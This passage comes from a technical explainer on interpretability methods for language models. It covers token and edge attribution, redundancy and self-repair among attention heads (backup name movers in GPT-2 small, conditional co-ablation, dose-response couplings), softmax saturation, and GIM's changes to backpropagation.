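These are the tokens that a sensible algorithm would use, but the score is not a causal effect. Only $\lambda_n$ comes from an intervention, which replaces the information the head gathered from all positions. The score then uses attention and vector length to divide the credit among tokens according to how much the head read from each, regardless of what effect that information had.

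In the following invented case, a head has a patching effect of 0.30, all of which comes from position 27.

| Position | Attention | Value length | Token score | Actual effect of removing the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 57 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Position 57 gets twice the score of position 27 but has no effect. The scores also sum to 0.90, three times the head's effect. Since attention and length are never negative, all the tokens a head reads get the same sign on a given sequence.

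PEAP's value score avoids these problems by using the direction of the change. In the form that Feldhus and colleagues give, leaving out a sign correction, it is

$$a_{ts}\, (v_s^{\text{clean}} - v_s^{\text{corrupt}}) \cdot \nabla_{z_t} M$$

where $z_t$ is the head's output before the output projection. This is also a product with an attention weight, but it estimates the result of a specific replacement and can be negative.

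In other interventions, Chowdhury and colleagues patched the residual stream at one position at a time, from a given layer onwards, together with the final token's queries. The effect was concentrated at position 27, which is good evidence that the model retrieves the difference from there. They didn't test position 57, and they found no comparable effect at 25, 33 or 55. Those three could still play a role, because the patched queries may already contain the result of finding the match.

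In another experiment, swapping the keys of positions 25 and 27 moved probability towards the answer that uses the difference at 25, but the original answer remained more likely. Both experiments changed many layers at once, so neither tests the score that the formula gives a token through one head.

### Blocking one connection

A direct test is to block one head's attention to one token. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) does this by setting the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the token gets zero weight and the other tokens share the weight it would have had. The study blocks attention from the token for an identity to a cultural item associated with that identity. As controls, it blocks the same heads' attention to the item from an identity not associated with it, and repeats the experiment with random heads.

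*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) compares the effect of blocking a head's attention to particular tokens with the head's total effect. A head in layer 30 influenced the choice between two similar codes for a note. Blocking its attention to earlier mentions of the competing code removed the head's whole effect in the median case, a change of 0.25 in the model's log-probability margin. Blocking its attention to matched mentions of other codes, as a control, removed none of the effect. Blocking mentions of the competing code had a larger effect than the control in all 92 notes.

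The head's influence disappears when it can't attend to those particular tokens, which establishes much more than a high attention weight would. This result still depends on the rest of the model being intact, and some of the change may come from the tokens that receive the attention instead.

### What finer scores cost

The number of units grows quickly. For one version of the IOI task, Haklay and colleagues counted an average of about 593,000 edges per prompt in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Gradients can be used to score every edge, but checking every edge by patching is impractical. If noise alone pushed one edge in a thousand above a cut-off, almost 600 false edges would pass in GPT-2 small and more than 25,000 in Llama-3-8B.

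More data would reduce the noise, but finer scoring takes more compute per prompt. Feldhus and colleagues had about 1.46 million candidate edges for one task in Gemma-3-12B, and limited compute restricted them to 100 to 500 prompt pairs per task. When they split the data in half for two other tasks, the circuits from the two halves shared only 22% and 26% of the edges found in either. Random circuits shared at most 7%, so the scores contained real information, but many individual edges depended on the sample.

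The distribution of an edge's score over token positions may be more stable than whether the edge appears in the circuit. Makou and colleagues extracted circuits three times for each kind of input. Edges specific to one kind usually appeared in only one or two of the three circuits. When two circuits shared edges, those edges had almost the same distribution of scores over positions, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98. The prompts all had the same layout, which makes such agreement more likely.

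The need for aligned inputs is harder to remove. Schemas allow spans of different lengths, but they must come in the same order. Haklay and colleagues therefore had to analyse IOI prompts that begin "Mary and John" separately from those that begin "John and Mary", even though the task is the same. Feldhus and colleagues also needed the two prompts in each pair to have the same number of tokens. For a single decision, only this match in length within the pair is necessary, since there are no other prompts to average over.

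## Redundancy among heads

Suppose heads A and B can both copy the name "Mary" to the output, and either one is enough to give it a logit of 3.0. Removing either one alone leaves the logit unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 3.0. Single ablations therefore give both heads a score of 0, and the Shapley value gives each 1.5.

The interaction between two heads is the effect of removing them together minus the sum of their separate effects. If $D(S)$ is the drop in the output after ablating the set $S$, then

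$$I(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\})$$

The interaction here is 3.0. It would be zero if the separate effects added up to the joint effect, and it is negative when single ablations count the same effect twice. In the first section's two-layer example, head C only passed on what head A had fetched. Their separate effects were 3.6 and 0.6 and their joint effect was 3.6, so the interaction was −0.6.

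Testing pairs of heads can miss redundancy among larger groups. If three heads can each copy the name, removing any one or two of them has no effect, and every pairwise interaction is zero. Only removing all three shows that they matter. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing every pair means 10,296 tests, and testing every triple means 487,344.

Ablating a single head can leave the logit unchanged only if a later component or the final normalisation changes in response, which is called self-repair. Two heads doing the same thing at once are not enough for this kind of redundancy, because the logit is a sum of what the components write. If A and B both wrote 3.0, the logit would be 6.0, and removing either would lower it by 3.0.

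### Name movers and backups in GPT-2 small

The best-known case comes from the IOI task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 small's performance on this task to 26 heads. Three of them, the name movers, attend from the final position to the correct name and copy it. The researchers replaced the outputs of all three with their averages over prompts that contain three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

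Other heads had begun to copy the name. Wang and colleagues took the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with zero ablation and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

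| | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0.00 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Actual logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

Removing the name movers changes the logit difference by only a ninth of their direct contribution to it. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the backup heads, but those account for only about half of the compensation. The rest comes from heads that lowered the logit difference overall before the ablation and raised it afterwards.

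*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains part of this second half. Two late heads, head 7 of layer 10 (10.7) and head 10 of layer 11 (11.10), normally lower the logit of the right name. The study found that on ordinary text, 10.7 mainly suppresses copying. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", this makes a second "love" less likely and "war" more likely.

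On the IOI task, the two negative heads suppress "Mary" because the name movers predict it. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to this drop in suppression. The backups, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it.

Gong and colleagues also compared joint ablations with the sums of single ones:

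| Removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 heads | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Within each group, the effects of removing individual heads are roughly additive, so an engineer who tested only the name movers would find no sign of redundancy. Removing all 11 heads still leaves about half of the original logit difference, so other components also contribute.

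Such backups can be missing from a circuit that looks faithful. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the backups and negative heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56. They therefore added a test of completeness. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the full model and $F$ the average logit difference, then

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of heads removed from both. The full 26-head circuit did well when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, so even this carefully built circuit omits much of what the model can fall back on.

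### A backup and a counterweight can look the same

Backup heads and negative heads both reduce the effect of an ablation, but they lead to different conclusions about the ablated head. In two invented models, head A writes 3.0 to the logit. The first model also has a backup head, B, which writes nothing while A is present and 2.0 once A is removed. The second has a negative head, N, which always writes minus two thirds of what A writes.

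| | Model with backup B | Model with counterweight N |
|---|---|---|
| Intact logit | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit without A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit without B or N | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit without both | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Removing A lowers the logit by 1.0 in both models, which is 2.0 less than A's direct contribution. The interaction is also 2.0 in both, but only the first model has a second source for the answer. In the second model, the ablation score of 1.0 isn't an underestimate, because the counterweight kept 2.0 of what A wrote from reaching the output.

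We have to remove the other head to tell the models apart. Removing B alone doesn't change the logit, while removing N alone raises it by 2.0.

### The Hydra effect

In the layer ablations described in the first section, McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response. They gave a model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output at the final position with that layer's output on another prompt, using 15 different replacements. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's most likely answer.

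"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives examples in which removing an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, also lowered it less.

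These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would therefore have a total effect of about 0.6. The compensation in these layers was also quite regular; for layer 23 of 32, for example, a straight line relating direct effect to compensation explained 92% of the variance. Feed-forward layers provided nearly all the compensation for that layer.

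Early layers showed the opposite pattern, with large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they supply information that later layers use. So no single correction factor can convert one measure into the other.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, because a model trained this way would benefit from having spare parts. But the Chinchilla model, which also has backups, was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

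### Repair of single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and the IOI prompts all follow a few templates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads on ordinary text. In their main experiment, they used a million tokens from the training data of Pythia-1B and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They define self-repair as

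$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that later components compensated for the ablation of many late heads, in models of several families and sizes. This self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, later components more than made up for the ablated head, so the correct token's logit rose. For one Pythia-410M head with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the result of ablating the head there. A head's average self-repair is therefore a poor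 predictor of its self-repair in a single decision.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new scale $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

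Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head shrinks the scale by 2%. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across models, this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough indication because they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% to avoid extreme values. They also describe it as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

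The effect of rescaling depends on what we measure. A 2% increase adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3.0. Measuring the logit difference between two candidate answers therefore removes much of this error.

Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that help compensate for the loss of a head. The last feed-forward layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the strongest repairing neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. Different neurons did the repair on different text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. An engineer therefore could not prevent repair by freezing a fixed list of neurons.

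### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues set out to find the backups for a known group of heads. Their method, conditional co-ablation (CoAx), asks which other heads become more important once that group is gone. Let $S$ be the group, $u$ another head, and $z_K$ the model's logits after ablating the set $K$. The method compares two effects of removing $u$:

$$\delta_u = z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}} \qquad\qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}$$

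The score is the growth in the size of the effect:

$$\text{CoAx}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u), \qquad \mathcal{E}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_w p_w \big(\delta_w - \bar\delta\big)^2$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability that the intact model gives to word $w$, and $\bar\delta$ is the average logit change weighted by these probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of the logit changes under the same weighting, so likely words count most. Raising every logit by the same amount gives a score of zero, which is correct because the model's predictions don't change. The score doesn't require gradients or a list of right answers. Computing it for the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 284 runs over the prompts, including the intact run.

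Subtracting the first effect corrects for heads that are important whether or not the group is present. A backup head has a small effect when the group is present and a larger one when the group is absent, so its score is positive.

Gong and colleagues prove that some measurements on the intact model can't find a perfect backup. Their proof uses a small model in which $q$ is 1 while the main heads are present and 0 once they are gone. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant head $n$ both have an activation of 1, and ablating either one sets its activation to 0. The logits are

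$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,a_b\big]\, w$$

where $w$ is the answer's contribution. The irrelevant head doesn't appear in the formula.

| | Backup $b$ | Irrelevant head $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the intact model | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient in the intact model, $(1-q)\,w$ for $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it after the main heads | $w$ | 0 |

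Any score computed only from the first three rows must be the same for both heads. Single ablation, attribution patching and many related methods use only those rows. A score based on pairs of units could still detect this backup in an intact model, because the second derivative with respect to $q$ and $a_b$ is $-w$. A score based on what each head attends to could also detect it.

The change in head $u$'s effect, $\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u$, equals the sum of all interactions between $u$ and members of $S$, including those among three or more heads. In the example of three heads that can each copy a name, choosing two of them as $S$ reveals the third, although every pairwise interaction is zero.

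But choosing only one of the three as $S$ reveals nothing, because the remaining two still compensate for each other. CoAx can therefore miss backups that have backups of their own. It also requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

### How well conditional co-ablation works

The main test was to recover the eight documented backup heads on the IOI task. The table gives the ROC AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

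| Method | Model measured | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\* | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the effect after removing the name movers | Ablated | 0.758 |
| CoAx | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in AtP\* score | Both | 0.938 |
| Similar activity to the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

CoAx is much better than the usual attribution scores at this task. The result for AtP\* suggests that comparing the two states matters more than the particular score. Because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, a method can have a high AUC and still rank other heads above some of them. CoAx's top eight heads included only four of the backups.

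The last two rows show that the intact model does contain strong clues, which is consistent with the limits of the proof. But the attention score works only because we already know that name movers attend to the right name.

Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the effect of removing them. Removing these sets instead of the name movers lowered the AUC to about 0.40. The method therefore responded to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

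The comparison favors CoAx because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues addressed this by defining five backups using only attention and direct effects in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on these and single ablation scored 0.444, which is good evidence that the main result doesn't depend on the original labels.

They also tested whether the selected heads cause the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze eight heads at their original outputs so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal.

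| Heads frozen | Documented backups among them | Further drop in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
| Top eight by CoAx | 4 | 0.90 |
| Top eight by similar activity | 3 | 1.97 |
| Top eight by AtP\* | 0 | 1.36 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The heads chosen by CoAx account for some of the repair, but the heads chosen by AtP\*, none of which is a documented backup, account for more. The eight documented backups evidently fall far short of explaining all the compensation. Counterweights may be part of the reason, because a frozen counterweight keeps suppressing a signal that is no longer there.

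Evidence from other settings is weaker. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads under three prompt or sequence formats and compared each remaining head's score with how much that head compensated for the removal. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

Next they tested eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. For each method, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by that method. The table shows the damage relative to removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

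| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | AtP\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 7.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 22.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 2.11 |
| Average over families | 6.70 | 4.20 | 6.86 |

CoAx beat random selection on all eight models, but AtP\* had a slightly higher average and single ablation did better on three models. A method can also score well on this test by finding heads that are important to the task, even if they are not backups. The results therefore show that CoAx selects useful heads in other models, but not that it is the best way to find them.

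### Compensation as a fixed coupling

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair occurs because components that already opposed the ablated one have less to oppose, not because components switch on after the ablation.

An ordinary ablation can't test this, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead gradually varied the strength of a signal. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked the model whether each was true. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carried just over half of the total effect on the answer.

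Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement. They set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a')$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model. At 0, the neuron has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. Zero ablation and mean ablation also correspond to doses, but those doses vary from prompt to prompt and the researcher does not choose them.

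At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the right answer. They did this by replacing its value with the one it takes on the partner statement. The contributions approximately followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the coupling. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is $-0.33 - 0.73\lambda$.

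| Dose $\lambda$ | State of the core | Neuron's contribution to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | −1.06 |
| 0 | Signal removed | −0.33 |
| −1 | Signal reversed | +0.40 |

The neuron opposes whichever answer the core supports, right or wrong. Its coupling to the core stays the same when the core switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91% of the variance at doses of ½ and −½, depending on the model. This shows that the response was gradual, though a quadratic curve predicted the same points considerably better than a line. The response levelled off beyond a dose of −1, so the law applies only within the range of normal activations.

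Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the strength of a coupling from the weights. They compared the direction a core neuron writes in with the directions a later component reads from, and the result had a rank correlation of between 0.55 and 0.82 with the size of $\gamma_r$. Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes they examined.

The main experiments cover only one task and read the answer from only one position. The components were neurons and similar small units, chosen because their output favours or suppresses words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may be specific to that selection.

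Ahmad and colleagues also tested whole heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They varied the signal in two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, and measured the ten heads in later layers that belong to the known circuit. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes.

| Head | Role in earlier work | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative head | −0.886 | 0.021 |
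| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 |

The slopes for heads 10.6 and 10.1 are too small to distinguish from zero. The response of 11.10, the other negative head, was curved but became straight once the researchers controlled 10.7 as well. This fits earlier evidence from McDougall and colleagues that 10.7 and 11.10 partly compensate for each other.

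### Where the two accounts conflict

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behaviour on the IOI task is the release of a coupling that was already active, whereas Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active. Ablation doesn't change the weights, so on both accounts the capacity to compensate exists beforehand. The accounts differ on what the compensating heads do in the intact model.

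A straight-line response can't show whether a head is a backup or a counterweight. In the small model from Gong and colleagues' proof, the backup contributes $(1-q)\,w = w - qw$. This is a straight line in $q$ with a negative slope, so the backup counts as a counterweight under the dose study's definition, even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. Even a head that supports the right answer from the start, and supports it more strongly as the core weakens, could be called a counterweight.

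The intact contribution, $\text{own}_r + \gamma_r$, is more informative. It is negative for a head that opposes the answer, zero for a dormant one and positive for one that already helps. The Gemma neuron and the negative heads on the IOI task clearly oppose the answer. The eight documented backups, as a group, already helped, directly adding 0.57 to the logit difference before the name movers were removed.

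The two studies do agree that compensation is gradual. When Gong and colleagues removed 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the name movers' output, the backups' outputs grew by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0%, with no sign of a threshold at which they switched on.

The two studies differ more sharply over head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a clear example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the ablation, but it barely responded in the dose study.

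The interventions may explain the difference. Changing the dose alters only what distinguishes one name from the other, and leaves in place the part of the name movers' output that is the same for both names. If head 10.6 responds to a general signal that some name has been copied, a dose of 0 would leave that signal intact, while deleting the name movers would remove it. McDougall and colleagues found that most backup heads depend little on the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the right name's logit. The negative heads depend on it more, which fits the steep slope of 10.7. Varying the shared part of the output separately would test this explanation.

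Both accounts can therefore be right about different heads. The negative heads and many late neurons are counterweights, while some backups provide a second route to the answer, though they may not be specialized as backups. Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, and that they start doing so on the IOI task when given the same residual stream input as the name movers. A head may be dormant on one kind of prompt only because an earlier head has already performed the same function.

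### Effects on head rankings

The two invented models show how each measure ranks the heads. A higher score means that the head supports the answer more.

| Score | A | Backup B | A | Counterweight N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Effect when removed alone | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Effect when removed after the other head | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Shapley value | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

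Ablating one head at a time reduces A's score in both models and misses B entirely. It finds N, but ranking heads by absolute score would place N above A. Direct effects show what A writes, but they also miss B and don't account for how much of A's output N cancels.

CoAx searches for heads whose effect grows from the second row to the third. It finds B, whose effect grows from 0 to 2.0, but ranks N low because the size of N's effect shrinks from 2.0 to 0. A search with CoAx can therefore find the backups and still miss much of the compensation.

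Repair matters less when the goal is only to decide which heads belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head often stays near the top even after repair lowers its score. Heads near the cut-off can still end up on the wrong side, especially since some heads are repaired much more than others.

The problem is more serious on the IOI task. Each name mover head directly adds an average of 0.84 to the logit difference, but removing one lowers the difference by only 0.10 on average. Removing a backup head lowers it by an average of 0.05, so single ablation makes the model's main copying heads look only slightly more important than heads that do little in the intact run. Normalisation distorts rankings less when the output is a logit difference, and freezing the normalisation scale removes that distortion.

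### Why deleting the copied token still works

Deleting the token that the heads copy avoids much of this problem. In the example with two interchangeable heads, both copy "Mary" from the same position, so deleting the name leaves neither with anything to copy, and the logit falls by the full 3.0. The token's score therefore equals the heads' joint effect, and we can measure it without knowing which heads are involved.

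The same holds for name movers and backups on the IOI task. Removing the name movers still lets later heads copy "Mary" from the text, but replacing "Mary" with another name removes it for every head at once. Wang and colleagues used this when they took replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names, which have no single correct name to copy.

In the second invented model, however, N is a counterweight to A. If we delete the token that A reads, A writes nothing and N has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls from 1.0 to 0. The token gets a score of 1.0, which correctly measures how much the output depended on it, even though A wrote 3.0.

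Token deletion gives the same score of 1.0 whether one head contributed that much or a stronger head was partly cancelled. It also gives the same score of 3.0 whether one head copied the name or any of ten could have. It therefore can't show how many heads an engineer would have to disable to stop the model from using the name.

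## Redundancy among tokens and inside the softmax

Deleting a token fails in the opposite case, when the prompt states a fact twice and one head reads both statements. Suppose a prompt says twice that a meeting is in Rome, and a single head completes "The meeting is in" by copying the name. Suppose also that the head gives each "Rome" an attention weight of 0.45 and the rest of the text a total of 0.1. At a weight of 1, either "Rome" would add 4.0 to the logit for "Rome", while the rest of the text would add nothing.

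| Intervention | Head's contribution | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | – |
| Delete either statement | 3.27 | 0.33 |
| Delete both statements | 0.00 | 3.60 |
| Zero the head | 0.00 | 3.60 |

Removing one statement raises the other's softmax weight to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so the two leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.65, less than a fifth of the joint effect. Ablating the head shows the full effect of 3.60, just as deleting a name did when two heads could copy it, but doesn't show which part of the text the head used. If the prompt had two statements and the model had two interchangeable heads, removing one statement or one head would miss the effect.

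Holding the attention weights fixed gives each statement a score of 0.45 × 4.0 = 1.8. This score divides the credit fairly but poorly predicts the effect of deleting one statement.

### Repeated facts in real documents

Reports often restate a chart in the text or repeat a figure in the summary. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such copies in 220 questions about long documents with charts and tables. In the main test sample, 19.5% of the questions that could be analysed needed a fact that the document also stated somewhere other than the location listed in the benchmark. Across all samples, the share for financial reports was 14 of 26.

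They then took questions that a model had answered correctly with a copy of the key text in its input. First they masked only the listed location, then every location they had found. The last column gives the result of masking the listed location when the key text appeared nowhere else.

| Model | Questions with a copy | Still correct, listed location masked | Still correct, all locations masked | Still correct, fact stated once |
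|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

For 41 to 56% of these questions, the answer survived the first mask but not the second. The samples are small, and an AI model annotated them, though two human reviewers checked 60 questions. In each of two benchmarks, the reviewers found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that the model had marked as free of copies. Missed copies may partly explain why some answers survived even the second mask.

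Yuan and colleagues point out that masking one copy of a fact tests whether that copy is necessary, and masking every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model read.

The model's memory can also duplicate information in the input. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion scores can be used to distinguish claims that came from the supplied text from claims the model already knew. Leave-one-out had a ROC AUC of 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the whole text did somewhat better, at 0.62 to 0.75. On one of the models, ContextCite reached only 0.51 with 64 random ablations per claim, so more ablations didn't help. If the model can produce the same claim from another passage or from memory, deleting a passage changes little, even if the claim came from that passage.

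### Attention self-repair

The repair in the Rome example happens within one head. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair. In the paper's example, a head gives three positions weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

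If we ablate the first position's attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, the weights become 0, 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If we ablate both, all the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

Gradients miss the effect too. Let $z_k$ be the attention score for position $k$, $a_k$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_k = \partial f / \partial a_k$ the slope of the output $f$ with respect to that weight. As in the derivation of AttnLRP's softmax rule, the chain rule gives

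$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_j \Big( g_j - \sum_k a_k\, g_k \Big)$$

Since the weights add up to 1, we can rewrite this as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_j \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\, (g_j - g_k)$$

Each term compares position $j$ with another position $k$. The term is zero if the two positions have the same content, because $g_j - g_k$ is then zero, and it is small if position $k$ has almost no weight, because $a_k$ is then close to zero. When all the positions that receive substantial attention carry the same content, every term is therefore small, and the slope is close to zero.

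In the example, $g$ is 1, 1 and 0. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so let the weights be 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The slope for the first score is 0.495 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.005, although the slope for its weight is 1. The slopes for the first two scores add up to only 0.01, while ablating both lowers the output by 0.99. The pair is saturated in the same way as the single position in the earlier section on activation patching.

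AtP\* recomputes the softmax after patching a key, but this doesn't solve the problem because it patches only one key at a time. It would correctly show that changing one key does almost nothing. The value vectors are easier to score. With the weights fixed, replacing the first value with 0 lowers the output by 0.5, and the two value effects add up to the full output.

Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the 1% of attention weights that contributed most to the output. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and the slopes $g_k$ at all such positions were nearly equal. Every input contained some, and the average ranged from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had more effect than the two separate ablations combined. Because they selected the cases for having similar slopes,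 the result confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how much it distorts a typical attribution.

### GIM's three changes to backpropagation

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method that tries to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts at once. GIM modifies only the backward pass.

GIM's first change addresses attention self-repair by dividing all the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before computing the softmax gradient, which flattens the weights. In the example, 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The formula then gives a slope of 0.467 × 0.066 = 0.031 for the first score, about six times the original, because the third position now has enough weight for the difference in content to affect the slope. The adjustment is a rule of thumb that Edin and colleagues found by experiment, and in this example it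 still gives far less than the joint effect.

GIM also treats the normalisation divisor as a constant. This removes the rescaling, described in the previous section, that makes up for part of an ablated head's contribution.

GIM's third change corrects double counting in products. Suppose a number $x = 3$ gives a query of $4x = 12$ and a key of $5x = 15$, so their product is 180. Setting $x$ to zero removes all 180. But the gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by $x$ gives 360, because this counts the full product twice, once through the query and once through the key. GIM halves the gradient where queries are multiplied by keys, where attention weights are multiplied by values, and in the product inside the feed-forward networks of recent models. AttnLRP splits relevance equally at products for much the same reason. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too crude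 when a component affects mainly the query or mainly the key.

### How well GIM works

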